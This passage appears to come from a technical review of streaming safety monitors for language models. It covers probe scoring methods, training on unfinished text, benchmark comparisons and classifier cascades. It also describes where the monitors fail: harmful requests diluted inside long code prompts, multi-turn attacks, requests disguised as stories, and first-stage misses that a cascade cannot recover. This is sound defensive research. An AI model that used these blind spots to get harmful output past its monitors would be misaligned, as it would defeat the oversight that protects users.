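where each maximum runs over the tokens up to t. No amount of harmless text can lower this score. But more text gives every head more chances to produce a stray high value, and the heads' peaks can come from unrelated passages. In the ten-token example, a single maximum would reach 0.9 at token 3 and stop the output before the harmful passage had begun.

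**Maximum of rolling means.** This method averages the scores within each window of M consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average so far:

s_t = the largest value of (a_{j−M+1} + … + a_j) / M for any j from M to t

The stray score at token 3 raises the three-token mean only to 0.37, while the harmful passage raises it to 0.83, where it stays. The right window length depends on the length of the passages the operator wants to catch. With a window of ten tokens, the method would score this example 0.40, the same as the plain mean, and miss the passage. Google's version weights the tokens in each window by attention instead of equally.

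A monitor can update all five methods with a fixed amount of work per token and then discard the activations. It has to store the following between tokens:

| Method | Stored between tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of the scores and the number of tokens |
| Moving average | The current average |
| Attention | The current average and the total weight, for each head |
| Hard maximum | The highest score so far, for each head |
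| Maximum of rolling means | The most recent scores in the window and the highest mean so far |

The attention probe's update is less obvious, because each new token changes the weights of all the old ones. But it changes them by the same factor. If β is the new token's share of the total weight, then

s_t = s_{t−1} + β(v_t − s_{t−1})

This is a moving average in which α varies from token to token.

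Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe with the mean of a 16-token window, then switched to a moving average for deployment because it requires storing only one number. They didn't try training with the moving average. Storing sixteen numbers per conversation would take very little memory, so the switch seems convenient but not necessary.

Designers also have to decide whether to average raw scores or probabilities. Suppose one token in a window of 16 has a raw score of 20 and the others have −1. The mean raw score is about 0.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58. The mean probability is only about 0.31, because no token can contribute more than 1 to the sum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged probabilities. The later system, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, averages raw scores, so a single extreme token has more influence on the result.

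### Long prompts in Google's tests

Google tested these methods on its Gemini models in a setting where dilution is extreme. Its researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 short examples, largely requests for help with cyberattacks and ordinary user requests. They then tested the probes on harmful requests embedded in large collections of program code. Harmless prompts built in much the same way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

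| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, short harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks, as expected from dilution. The moving average and MultiMax caught nearly all of them but raised many more false alarms on long harmless prompts. The rolling probe kept both errors low, and Google selected it for further experiments because its overall test error was significantly lower than that of the other four. Google set each probe's threshold separately by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, so the rows don't compare the probes at equal false alarm rates. With a lower threshold,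 the attention probe would probably have caught more attacks but raised some false alarms.

Another result isolates the effect of the hard maximum. When Google trained a probe with attention weights but scored it with maxima, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem. It missed 1.34% of the attacks and flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

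Aside from the difficulty with long prompts, the rolling probe missed 26.25% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of a conversation and 42.46% of requests that a language model had disguised as stories. Combining token scores in a better way can't help if the individual scores don't reflect the harm.

Google also compared the probes with language models prompted to act as classifiers, and its conclusion conflicts with its own figures. The text claims that a rolling attention probe scored with maxima outperformed all the language models. That probe's weighted error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat only the smallest model, Flash Lite, at 3.71%. The order is sensitive to the weights. When Google reduced the weight of missed attacks to a fifth, the selected rolling probe had an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for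 Flash. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, so a fair reading is that the best probes came close to the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost. (Google also combined the two in a cascade, a design that a later section covers.)

All of these tests screened inputs, and Google didn't examine whether the probes could flag an output partway through. The results would carry over to that task better for some methods than for others. A running maximum never falls, so its final value shows whether it ever crossed the threshold. A mean or an attention average can cross early and fall back, so checking it after every token would catch more harmful texts than the table suggests, but also raise more false alarms.

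### Re-using whole layers

A weighted sum can only use what the activations already express in a simple form. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried a more powerful classifier that still shares most of its computation with the monitored model. They copied the model's final layer, retrained the copy to detect harm, and fed it activations from the layer below. The original final layer still produces the text, so training the classifier can't change the model's answers.

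On prompts about biological weapons, this classifier performed about as well as a separate model that used 25% as much computation as the monitored one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the classifier's own computation at 4.25% of the monitored model's, but they call that figure illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its architecture confidential. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement. This suggests that the larger model's representations matter more than the number of layers adapted to the task.

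The shared classifiers had a higher validation loss than separate models with the same test performance. They apparently generalized better to unfamiliar attacks, perhaps because they drew on a larger model. But as in the other Anthropic test, the attackers had been working against different systems and didn't know about these classifiers.

This design is less suited to streaming than a linear probe because the classifier gives its verdict by completing a short question appended to the text, which the monitored model also has to process. To update the verdict, the operator would have to append the question to the new prefix and have the model process it again, which is practical every few sentences but hardly at every token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues screened only prompts, where one verdict was enough.

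### Re-using the draft head

A monitor can also reuse the small network that many language models include for speculative decoding. This network drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. In some recent models, the drafting network is a single layer attached to the main model, called a draft head. It keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far.

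Zhang and colleagues turn this head into a classifier by giving it a learned list of numbers, called a soft prompt, in place of the next token. The head processes the soft prompt together with the cached text, and a weighted sum of the result gives the score. The operator can repeat this step with more soft prompts, each building on the last result. With five soft prompts on Qwen3.5-27B, training adjusts only about 18,000 numbers. The classifier reads text only after the main model has confirmed it and discards its own intermediate results, so it doesn't interfere with drafting.

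Speculative probing scores a whole prefix at once, which affects how much computation it needs in streaming. For a text of n tokens and a model of width d, Zhang and colleagues report that the computation for one verdict is proportional to d² + nd. For MultiMax, it is n × d × d′, where d′ is the width of a small network inside the probe, 100 in their tests. With n = 1,000 and d = 3,584, the width they give for Qwen3.5-27B, these formulas give about 16 million for speculative probing and 358 million for MultiMax.

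That comparison assumes a single verdict at the end. MultiMax's 358 million covers an updated score after every token, whereas running the speculative probe that often would take about 14.6 billion. By these formulas, the speculative probe takes less computation only if the operator checks less often than about once every 40 tokens. The formulas omit constant factors, so the true threshold could be quite different, but frequent checks clearly favour methods that keep a running state.

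The two methods were similarly accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained both on 10,000 prompts in several languages, labelled safe or unsafe, and tested them on 500 more. On the 27B model, the best speculative probe got 78.2% right and MultiMax 77.8%. On the 9B model, MultiMax led by 80.5% to 78.2%. With only 500 test prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The speculative probes also beat Llama Guard 3, which got 67.3% right but hadn't been trained on this dataset.

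The difference was larger when Zhang and colleagues applied the 9B probes to WildGuardMix without retraining. A speculative probe scored 79.0%, while MultiMax fell to 69.0%. This is one transfer test on one model, but it suggests that a head trained to predict text may provide features that generalize better than maxima over single tokens. Most of the safety prompts were under 50 tokens, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would handle a long answer in progress.

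## Training a classifier to judge unfinished text

A monitor that scores an output at every token has to learn from labeled examples of unfinished text, but most datasets only have labels for complete outputs. Copying each output's label to all of its prefixes is simple, but it gives the classifier contradictory examples.

### Why a label for the whole output misleads

Suppose two outputs in the training data both begin "A pin tumbler lock has a row of spring-loaded pins." One continues with the history of locks and is labelled harmless (y = 0). The other explains how to break into a particular neighbour's flat and is labelled harmful (y = 1). The opening sentence is harmless in both, but if each unfinished text gets the label of its full output, the classifier trains on that sentence once with a 0 and once with a 1.

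Classifiers of this kind usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy. If q is the probability of harm that the classifier gives a text, the loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. Nothing distinguishes the two outputs before they diverge, so the shared prefix gets a single q, and its total loss is

−log q − log(1 − q)

The derivative is −1/q + 1/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the score of a harmless sentence to 0.5, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out. More generally, if a share π of the training outputs with this prefix turn harmful, the loss is lowest at q = π.

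This value is a reasonable forecast of how the output will end, but it doesn't measure whether the text so far is harmful. It also depends on the share of harmful outputs in the training data. In FineHarm, a dataset described below, 44% of the outputs are harmful. A classifier trained on it would give a score of about 0.44 to an opening that is equally common in harmful and harmless outputs, even if only one in a thousand real outputs with that opening turned harmful.

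### What counts as a false alarm

A detector estimates whether harm is already present in the text, while a forecaster estimates whether it is likely to come. An alarm raised before any harm appears is therefore a mistake for a detector but can be correct for a forecaster.

| Text so far | Likely continuation | Actual continuation | Alarm from a detector | Alarm from a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
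| Harmful | Any | Any | Correct | Correct |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | False alarm | Correct |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | False alarm | Justified, but the output was harmless |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | False alarm | False alarm |

The third row complicates testing a forecaster. If 80% of the continuations of a prefix are harmful, an alarm is justified, but one in five of the outputs it stops would have been harmless. A test on recorded outputs counts each of those as a false alarm.

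Such tests are too lenient in the second row because they usually compare alarms with the label of the whole output. An alarm raised before any harm has appeared then counts as a success, so a detector can score well by reacting to a suspicious prompt.

### Labels for every token

The most direct solution is to label the tokens. Li and colleagues did this for their Streaming Content Monitor. They collected about 43,600 responses with whole-response labels, then had a language model split each response into sentences and label every sentence. They kept the roughly 29,000 responses whose sentence labels agreed with the whole-response label, and called this dataset FineHarm. In each harmful sentence, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless. About a third of the words in harmful responses received a harmful label.

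Two other ways to find the harmful words were also tried. One looked for words to which an uncensored model and its safety-trained counterpart gave very different probabilities. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting words. A monitor trained on the part-of-speech labels reached a macro F1 of 97.9, against 89.9 and 92.8 for the alternatives. But these scores measure how well the monitor classifies whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence that the word labels are right.

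The labels are crude. In "Find the victim's email address", the rule marks "Find" as harmful, although a classifier that reads from left to right has no evidence of harm at that point. This is the shared-prefix problem within a single sentence.

The filter may also have made the test too easy, because Li and colleagues drew their test set from the filtered data. The filter kept 12,837 of the 14,064 harmful responses but only 16,245 of the 29,564 harmless ones. The harmless responses it removed presumably contained at least one sentence that the language model had labeled harmful, and those are the responses most likely to set off a false alarm.

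The training objective has three parts:

L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic

L_tok is the cross-entropy on the token labels. L_hol is the cross-entropy of a verdict on the whole response, which a second classification head computes from the last token. L_logic connects the two. If c is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest score of any token, then

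L_logic = −log(1 − c + c × m)

With c at 0.9, this loss is 1.27 when m is 0.2 and 0.05 when m is 0.95. It therefore penalizes the classifier for judging a response harmful without giving any token a high score. It does not penalize high token scores in a response judged harmless, because the loss is zero when c is zero, whatever the tokens score.

Li and colleagues remove the second head after training. They intend the head to make the token scores partly a prediction of how a response is likely to end. Without the logic term, macro F1 fell from 97.9 to 92.5 for the monitor with 1.5 billion weights and from 97.5 to 96.1 for the one with 7 billion.

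Increasing k, the number of harmful tokens needed to stop an output, from 1 to 10 raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues chose k = 4 for all three monitor sizes. The table gives macro F1 for these monitors and for classifiers of the same size trained only on complete responses.

| Weights | Ordinary classifier on complete responses | Same classifier on every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
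|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The ordinary classifiers did much worse on prefixes. The largest one caught 98% of the harmful responses but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones, compared with 2% for the monitor. Li and colleagues had warned that such classifiers stop harmful outputs late, but the main problem in their own test was false alarms. The two larger ordinary classifiers did best with k at 10 and θ at 0.9, the most lenient values that Li and colleagues tried, so an even more lenient rule might have helped.

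The ordinary 7-billion-weight classifier did worse than its smaller versions, so something probably went wrong in its training. The monitor's lead over it on complete responses therefore isn't good evidence that reading less text is better.

The monitor caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. It could have done this by detecting harmful words already written, without forecasting later ones. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, a third of which are labelled harmful. If the harmful words were evenly spread within each response, a perfect detector with k = 4 would stop after about a dozen words, or 3% of the text. The monitor stopped later than that, after 18% on average.

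Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025, was trained on data that mark the earliest token at which a response becomes unsafe, according to Kavumba and colleagues. Earlier prefixes count as safe, and everything from that token on counts as unsafe or controversial. FineHarm instead labels a harmless word as harmless even when it follows a harmful passage. Locating the boundary requires sampled continuations and a judge model, and the position applies only to the tokenizer that produced it. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an output after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Later work uses it as a baseline because anyone can download it.

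### Whole-output labels with a weighted loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use one label per output instead of labeling each token. They change how much each position contributes to the loss, so that the classifier no longer has to score the harmless opening of a harmful output as harmful.

They also smooth the scores during training, using the 16-token mean from the previous section as the running score s_t. If ℓ_t is the cross-entropy between σ(s_t) and the label of the whole output, M is the window length of 16, and n is the last position, the loss is

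L = w_M ℓ_M + … + w_n ℓ_n

w_t = e^{s_t/T} / (e^{s_M/T} + … + e^{s_n/T})

The weights add up to one and grow exponentially with the score. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, and as T grows, the weights become equal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set T to 1.

Suppose an output has three positions with running scores of −3, −3 and 3, so the first two look harmless and the third looks harmful.

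| Label of the whole output | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the output is harmful, a detector should produce these scores. Equal weights still give a high loss, because the two low scores don't match the label. The softmax weights give those positions only 0.25% of the total weight each, so the loss nearly disappears. If the output is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the softmax weights almost triple the loss. The larger penalty suits a streaming monitor, where one false alarm can block everything that follows.

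The weight has to depend on the signed score, not its absolute value. Otherwise, the two scores of −3 would each get as much weight as the 3, and training would again penalise the classifier for confidently recognising a harmless opening.

The formula doesn't reward early detection, a weakness that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't discuss. A harmful output has a low loss as long as one stretch of it gets a high score, whether that stretch comes near the beginning or at the very end. The weights also don't help at the start of training, when all positions have similar scores and the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. The wrong label on the harmless opening starts to count for less only as the classifier begins to find the harmful part.

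The labels came from a stronger external classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which estimated the probability of harm in each exchange between a user and the model. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges didn't improve it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then tested the probes with and without each change on the recorded attacks described in the previous section. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting missed the most attacks. Either change alone helped, and the two together worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones.

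The combination also beat two training methods from Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. One assigns each prefix the highest probability reached so far and compares that with the label. This imitates streaming, where an alarm can't be taken back, but the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring position in each prefix, and training can stall. The other method starts with ordinary probabilities and gradually shifts to the running maximum.

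All these comparisons measure recall at a fixed refusal rate on ordinary conversations. They do not show how quickly the classifier raised an alarm, because an attack counted as stopped if the alarm came at any point, even after most of the harmful answer had appeared. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues concede that this way of counting may underestimate how many attacks succeed.

### Forecasting from sampled continuations

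Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard treats the uncertain ending as the thing to learn. To label a prefix, they have language models continue it several times, score each completed response with a judge model, and average the scores:

v_t = (o₁ + o₂ + … + o₁₆) / 16

Here o₁ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for the first completed response. If 12 of the 16 completions are clearly harmful and the other four are clearly harmless, the prefix gets a label of 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict these labels by minimizing cross-entropy. For the complete response, it uses the ordinary label.

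Copying a recorded output's label to its prefixes is the same as estimating each prefix's risk from one continuation. The copied label has the same expected value as the average of several samples if the same models wrote the recorded and sampled outputs, but it is much noisier. For a prefix with a true risk of 0.75, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of 16 has a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the lock example, sampling would replace two contradictory labels with one estimate of how often such an opening leads to harm.

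Kavumba and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of four models, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The judge was a version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses. They sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because all the harmful responses in their training data came from such prompts. StreamGuard therefore had little opportunity to learn how a harmless request can lead to a harmful answer.

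The label for a prefix could be the maximum or minimum of its 16 scores instead of the mean. With the maximum, a prefix counts as harmful if even one continuation is. When each continuation has a 5% risk of harm, at least one of 16 will be harmful 56% of the time, so fairly safe prefixes are often labeled harmful. In the tests, using the maximum instead of the mean reduced missed harm from 4.9% to 3.8% but raised the false alarm rate from 4.5% to 6.8%. The minimum lowered false alarms slightly, to 4.1%, but raised missed harm to 8.6%.

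StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of harmful responses on time with the maximum and 82.5% with the minimum. The choice of continuation model also mattered, though somewhat less. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% on time when only Llama 3 8B wrote the continuations and 85.9% when only Qwen2.5 7B did. Because a forecast is about how a particular model would continue, the scores are likely to be off for an operator whose model refuses more or less often than the ones used in training. The number of labelled prefixes hardly mattered, and labelling about every eighth token worked nearly as well as labelling far more.

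The most direct comparison with boundary detection uses a test set from the Qwen team with 813 harmful responses. Annotators marked where the harm begins in each one, and an alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. Both systems needed two unsafe verdicts in a row to raise an alarm. The false alarm rates in the last column come from XSTest, a set of responses that includes harmless ones on alarming-sounding topics. Qwen3Guard-Stream was run in its strict setting, and all values are percentages.

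| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion weights | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard, 3 billion | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

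StreamGuard was on time more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every size, but forecasting may not be the reason. If forecasting made alarms earlier, late alarms should become rarer, but at 8 billion weights they became slightly more common. The whole gain came from about 24 responses that Qwen3Guard-Stream missed altogether. Different training data or a different base model could also have produced that gain.

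The test also barely measures forecasting, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses. In those responses, the forecaster has little besides the prompt from which to predict the harm, and an alarm on the first word counts the same as one at the end of the sentence. A better test would use responses that turn harmful after several harmless paragraphs, and others that begin the same way but stay harmless.

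StreamGuard's labels are attached to pieces of text rather than token positions, so a developer can reuse them to train a model with a different tokenizer. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on labels made for Llama's tokenizer missed only 3.5% of the harmful responses.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Forecasting can begin before the first token of the response. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt to predict some property of the response. The probes gave a prediction only when their confidence exceeded a threshold, which Ashok and May set on held-out data so that about 90% of the predictions would be right.

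In one experiment, the model was instructed to refuse malicious requests, and the probe predicted whether it would. The probe was confident about 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of these predictions were right. When the model had to decline questions that have no answer, the probe was confident about only 44% of the prompts in one dataset and 15% in another. When predicting whether the model would fail to produce a required data format, the probe was confident about somewhat more than 8% of the prompts in two datasets and none in the third.

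A refusal is easy to predict from a prompt because it is usually determined at the start. Harm that appears in the middle of a long, otherwise cooperative answer may be much harder to predict. Ashok and May report that their probes perform poorly on prompts that lead to longer outputs, which would limit how well a forecaster like StreamGuard could predict harm early in a long answer.

But their evidence for this is weak. The correlation between output length and prediction accuracy was −0.061, so length accounted for less than 0.4% of the variation. The tasks were mainly classification and question answering, so the results don't show how a probe would handle an answer of several thousand tokens. The finding justifies caution about long-range forecasts but doesn't rule out forecasting. A streaming monitor also has an easier task than a probe on the prompt, because it can revise its forecast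 as the text arrives and only has to predict harm shortly before it appears.

Another limit, which may matter more, is that Ashok and May's probes failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They attribute this to the model lacking the necessary knowledge. A false accusation against a real person would probably be hard to forecast too, because the harm depends on facts the model may not know.

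### Judging finished sentences

A single new token often adds little meaning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, therefore wait for the end of a sentence before they judge the text. The sentence stays in a buffer while the classifier reads the prompt and everything written so far, and the monitored model meanwhile continues with the next sentence. (A later section covers what such a buffer costs the user.)

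The training set, StreamSafe, contains about 62,000 items. Roughly 8,900 are complete conversations, and the rest are cut off at the end of a sentence. In each harmful response, an annotation marks the first harmful sentence. Prefixes that end before that sentence are labeled safe, even though the response later turns harmful. The prefix that ends with the marked sentence, the next two prefixes and the complete response are labeled unsafe. These are detection labels, so the shared opening in the lock example is labeled safe in both outputs.

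Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B first on the complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete conversations and prefixes, with the loss on prefixes weighted four times as heavily. The classifier writes a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe, followed by brief reasons. In the tests, "uncertain" counted as an alarm.

Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences, averaged over five test sets. The program that splits the text into sentences also breaks it at commas, so the pieces are short. They averaged about ten tokens in the timing tests, which makes two sentences perhaps 20 tokens. The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard-Stream on the four test sets that Yu and colleagues didn't build. A false alarm is an alarm at any point in a harmless response.

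| Test set | SentGuard, caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream, caught within two sentences | SentGuard, false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard caught more harmful responses early in every set, at similar false alarm rates. The difference on WildGuardTest is too large to explain by slightly more false alarms. But the test measures earliness from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins, so an alarm on the first sentence counts as a success even if the first harmful words come in the tenth.

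On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 83% of the harmful responses after the first piece of text, about ten tokens. It seems unlikely that so many already contained harm by then. SentGuard probably relied on the request and on a cooperative opening such as "Sure, here is how", despite an instruction to judge only the response. In that case, it is partly predicting harm, even though its labels are meant for detecting it.

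With training on prefixes, the classifier caught 88.7% of the harmful WildGuardTest responses within two sentences, against 61.3% for a version trained only on complete conversations. On StreamSafe's own test set, the figure rose from 66.9% to 89.8%. Yu and colleagues argue that prefix training did more than lower the threshold, because the gains persist when the classifier has read more sentences. But a lower threshold would also have caught more at every length, and the comparison doesn't include the false alarm rates needed to tell which explanation is right.

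They also test whether SentGuard still judges complete responses well. Its average F1 over the five test sets was 88.7, just ahead of 88.5 for the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete responses. SentGuard was trained on StreamSafe's training data, and when StreamSafe is excluded from the average, SentGuard scores 86.2 and Qwen3Guard 86.8. Training on prefixes seems to have done little damage to SentGuard's verdicts on complete text.

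### Which results can be ranked

StreamGuard and SentGuard each did better than Qwen3Guard-Stream at catching harm early. Each comparison used the same responses and the same definition of "early" for both systems. But the four training methods can't be ranked, because each paper measured timing differently.

| System | Test of timing | What counted as timely |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Held-out part of FineHarm | No cutoff; share of the response read before the alarm |
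| Probe with weighted loss | Recorded attacks on Anthropic's models | An alarm at any point |
| StreamGuard | 813 harmful responses from the Qwen team | An alarm by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| SentGuard | Five test sets | An alarm within a given number of sentences from the start |

StreamGuard's 92.6% on time and SentGuard's 90.5% within two sentences aren't directly comparable, because the two papers use different responses and count from different points. False alarm rates aren't a safe basis for comparison either, even on shared data. On the harmless XSTest responses, Yu and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 3.8% for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard-Stream, while Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.6% for the same model in its strict setting and 5.4% in its loose one. The two papers' results for this one model differ by at least 0.8 percentage points, which is more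 than the 0.1-point difference between StreamGuard's 4.5% and SentGuard's 4.6%.

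## Passing doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

Training on unfinished text makes a classifier more accurate on prefixes, but a small classifier will still give inconclusive scores to some of them. A cascade sends those cases to a larger classifier. The escalation rate is the share of cases that the first classifier passes on.

### A cascade that finds faces

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a cascade that detects faces by examining every small window of a photograph. Almost none of these windows contain a face. One difficult test set had 507 faces among 75 million windows.

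The first stage uses about 60 processor instructions to check two simple patterns of light and dark, such as whether the area around the eyes is darker than the cheeks. Viola and Jones lowered the threshold until this stage kept every face in a validation set. At that threshold, it also kept 40% of the windows without a face. The remaining windows go to a slightly larger classifier, trained only on windows that passed the first stage. This process continues through 38 stages, and a window rejected at any stage is not checked again.

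The full cascade has over 6,000 patterns but checked only about ten per window on average. It processed 15 images per second on a 700 MHz computer, whereas a single classifier with 200 patterns took 0.7 seconds per image.

Because a rejection at any stage is final, each stage of a long cascade has to keep nearly every face that reaches it. If each of the 38 stages kept 99% of the faces that reached it, only 68% would get through the whole cascade (0.99³⁸). To keep 90% overall, each stage would have to keep about 99.7%.

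### Expected cost

Cascades that screen language models usually have two stages. Let c₁ be the cost of running the first classifier on one case, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the escalation rate. Every case incurs c₁, and a share e of the cases also incurs c₂, so the expected cost per case is

c₁ + e × c₂

Running the second classifier on everything takes c₂ compute per case, so the cascade uses less compute whenever c₁ / c₂ is less than 1 − e. If the first stage takes almost no compute, the cascade reduces the total by a factor of about 1/e. The factor can't exceed c₂ / c₁, however few cases reach the second stage.

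The escalation rate depends on how the first stage treats harmful and harmless cases. If p is the share of harmful cases, r₁ the first stage's recall and f₁ its false alarm rate, then

e = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁

With p at 1%, r₁ at 98% and f₁ at 8%, the escalation rate is 8.9%, and most of it comes from false alarms. This is why Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count only harmless prompts when they calculate costs.

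They tested several first stages in front of a classifier as large as the monitored model. A moving-average probe and a retrained final layer worked best, and each cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. For illustration, they assume the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second stage and the retrained layer 4.25%. By the formula, a tenfold saving then allows the probe to pass on 9.9% of prompts and the retrained layer 5.75%. The probe was the best first stage when total compute was below 5% of the second stage's.

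With streaming, a probe that scores every token can escalate the same output several times, so e in the formula has to be the average number of second-stage runs per output, which may be higher than the share of outputs escalated. The average doesn't show the delay for escalated outputs, which have to wait for the second classifier, while most outputs never do.

### The limit on recall

In a one-sided cascade, the first stage passes on only suspicious cases, and its negative verdicts are final. A harmful output therefore gets a flag only if both stages flag it:

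recall of the cascade = r₁ × share of escalated harmful outputs that the second stage flags

The last factor is at most one, so the cascade's recall can't exceed r₁. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful outputs, even a perfect second stage can't raise the total above 95%, because it never receives the other 5%.

If the second stage keeps the threshold it would use alone, its own recall also limits the cascade's recall. Suppose the first classifier alone would catch 95% of harmful outputs and the second alone would catch 90%. The cascade catches 90% if the second classifier would also miss everything the first one misses, 85.5% if their mistakes are independent, and 85% if they miss entirely different outputs.

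A harmless output also has to trigger both stages to be flagged, so a cascade can reduce false alarms enough to more than make up for the lost recall. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than the second classifier alone. They suggest that the two classifiers make different mistakes, so a first stage with a low threshold removes many more of the second's false alarms than of its correct flags. With a high first-stage threshold, the lost recall outweighs the reduction in false alarms, and the cascade can do worse than the first stage alone.

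The relevant r₁ is the recall on cases the system will meet in use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their improvement on a fixed test set may not hold against someone who can reliably find inputs that the first stage misses.

### Suspicious cases or uncertain cases

A two-threshold cascade releases outputs with low first-stage scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the rest to the second classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested it as an improvement on their one-sided version. The polynomial probe's exit rule works the same way inside a single classifier.

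The following invented example has 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful.

| First-stage score | Harmful outputs | Second stage would flag | Harmless outputs | Second stage would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | – | 9,400 | – |
| Middle | 36 | 30 | 480 | 15 |
| High | 60 | 57 | 20 | 5 |

The one-sided cascade escalates the middle and high groups, while the two-threshold cascade escalates only the middle group and flags the entire high group.

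| Cascade | Escalation rate | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 5.96% | 87% | 0.20% |
| Two-threshold | 5.16% | 90% | 0.35% |

Neither cascade can catch more than 96% of the harmful outputs, because both release the low group. The upper threshold saves little computation, since few outputs score that high when harm is rare. It catches three harmful outputs that the second classifier would have released, but it also prevents the second classifier from correcting any of the first stage's 20 false alarms in the high group. The false alarm rate of a two-threshold cascade therefore can't fall below the first stage's rate at the upper threshold.

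An upper threshold makes most sense if the first stage is very reliable at high scores, or if the operator can't wait for the stronger classifier before stopping an output. For a probe that uses little compute but often flags harmless scientific questions, the one-sided version is safer for users.

### Anthropic's costs and refusal rates

In a January 2026 paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's safeguards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first, from the previous generation, has one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The second replaces them with a single exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the prompt. The third is a cascade of two external classifiers, the larger built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The fourth, described in the paper as production-grade, uses a probe as the first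 stage and another classifier built on Haiku 4.5 as the second.

| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the third version, the first classifier costs about one third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic reaches the second. With c₂ set to 1, the expected cost is

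1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77%, which matches the published share. That 0.333 limits the saving to threefold, even if the first stage escalates nothing.

In the fourth version, the probe is nearly free and escalates about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

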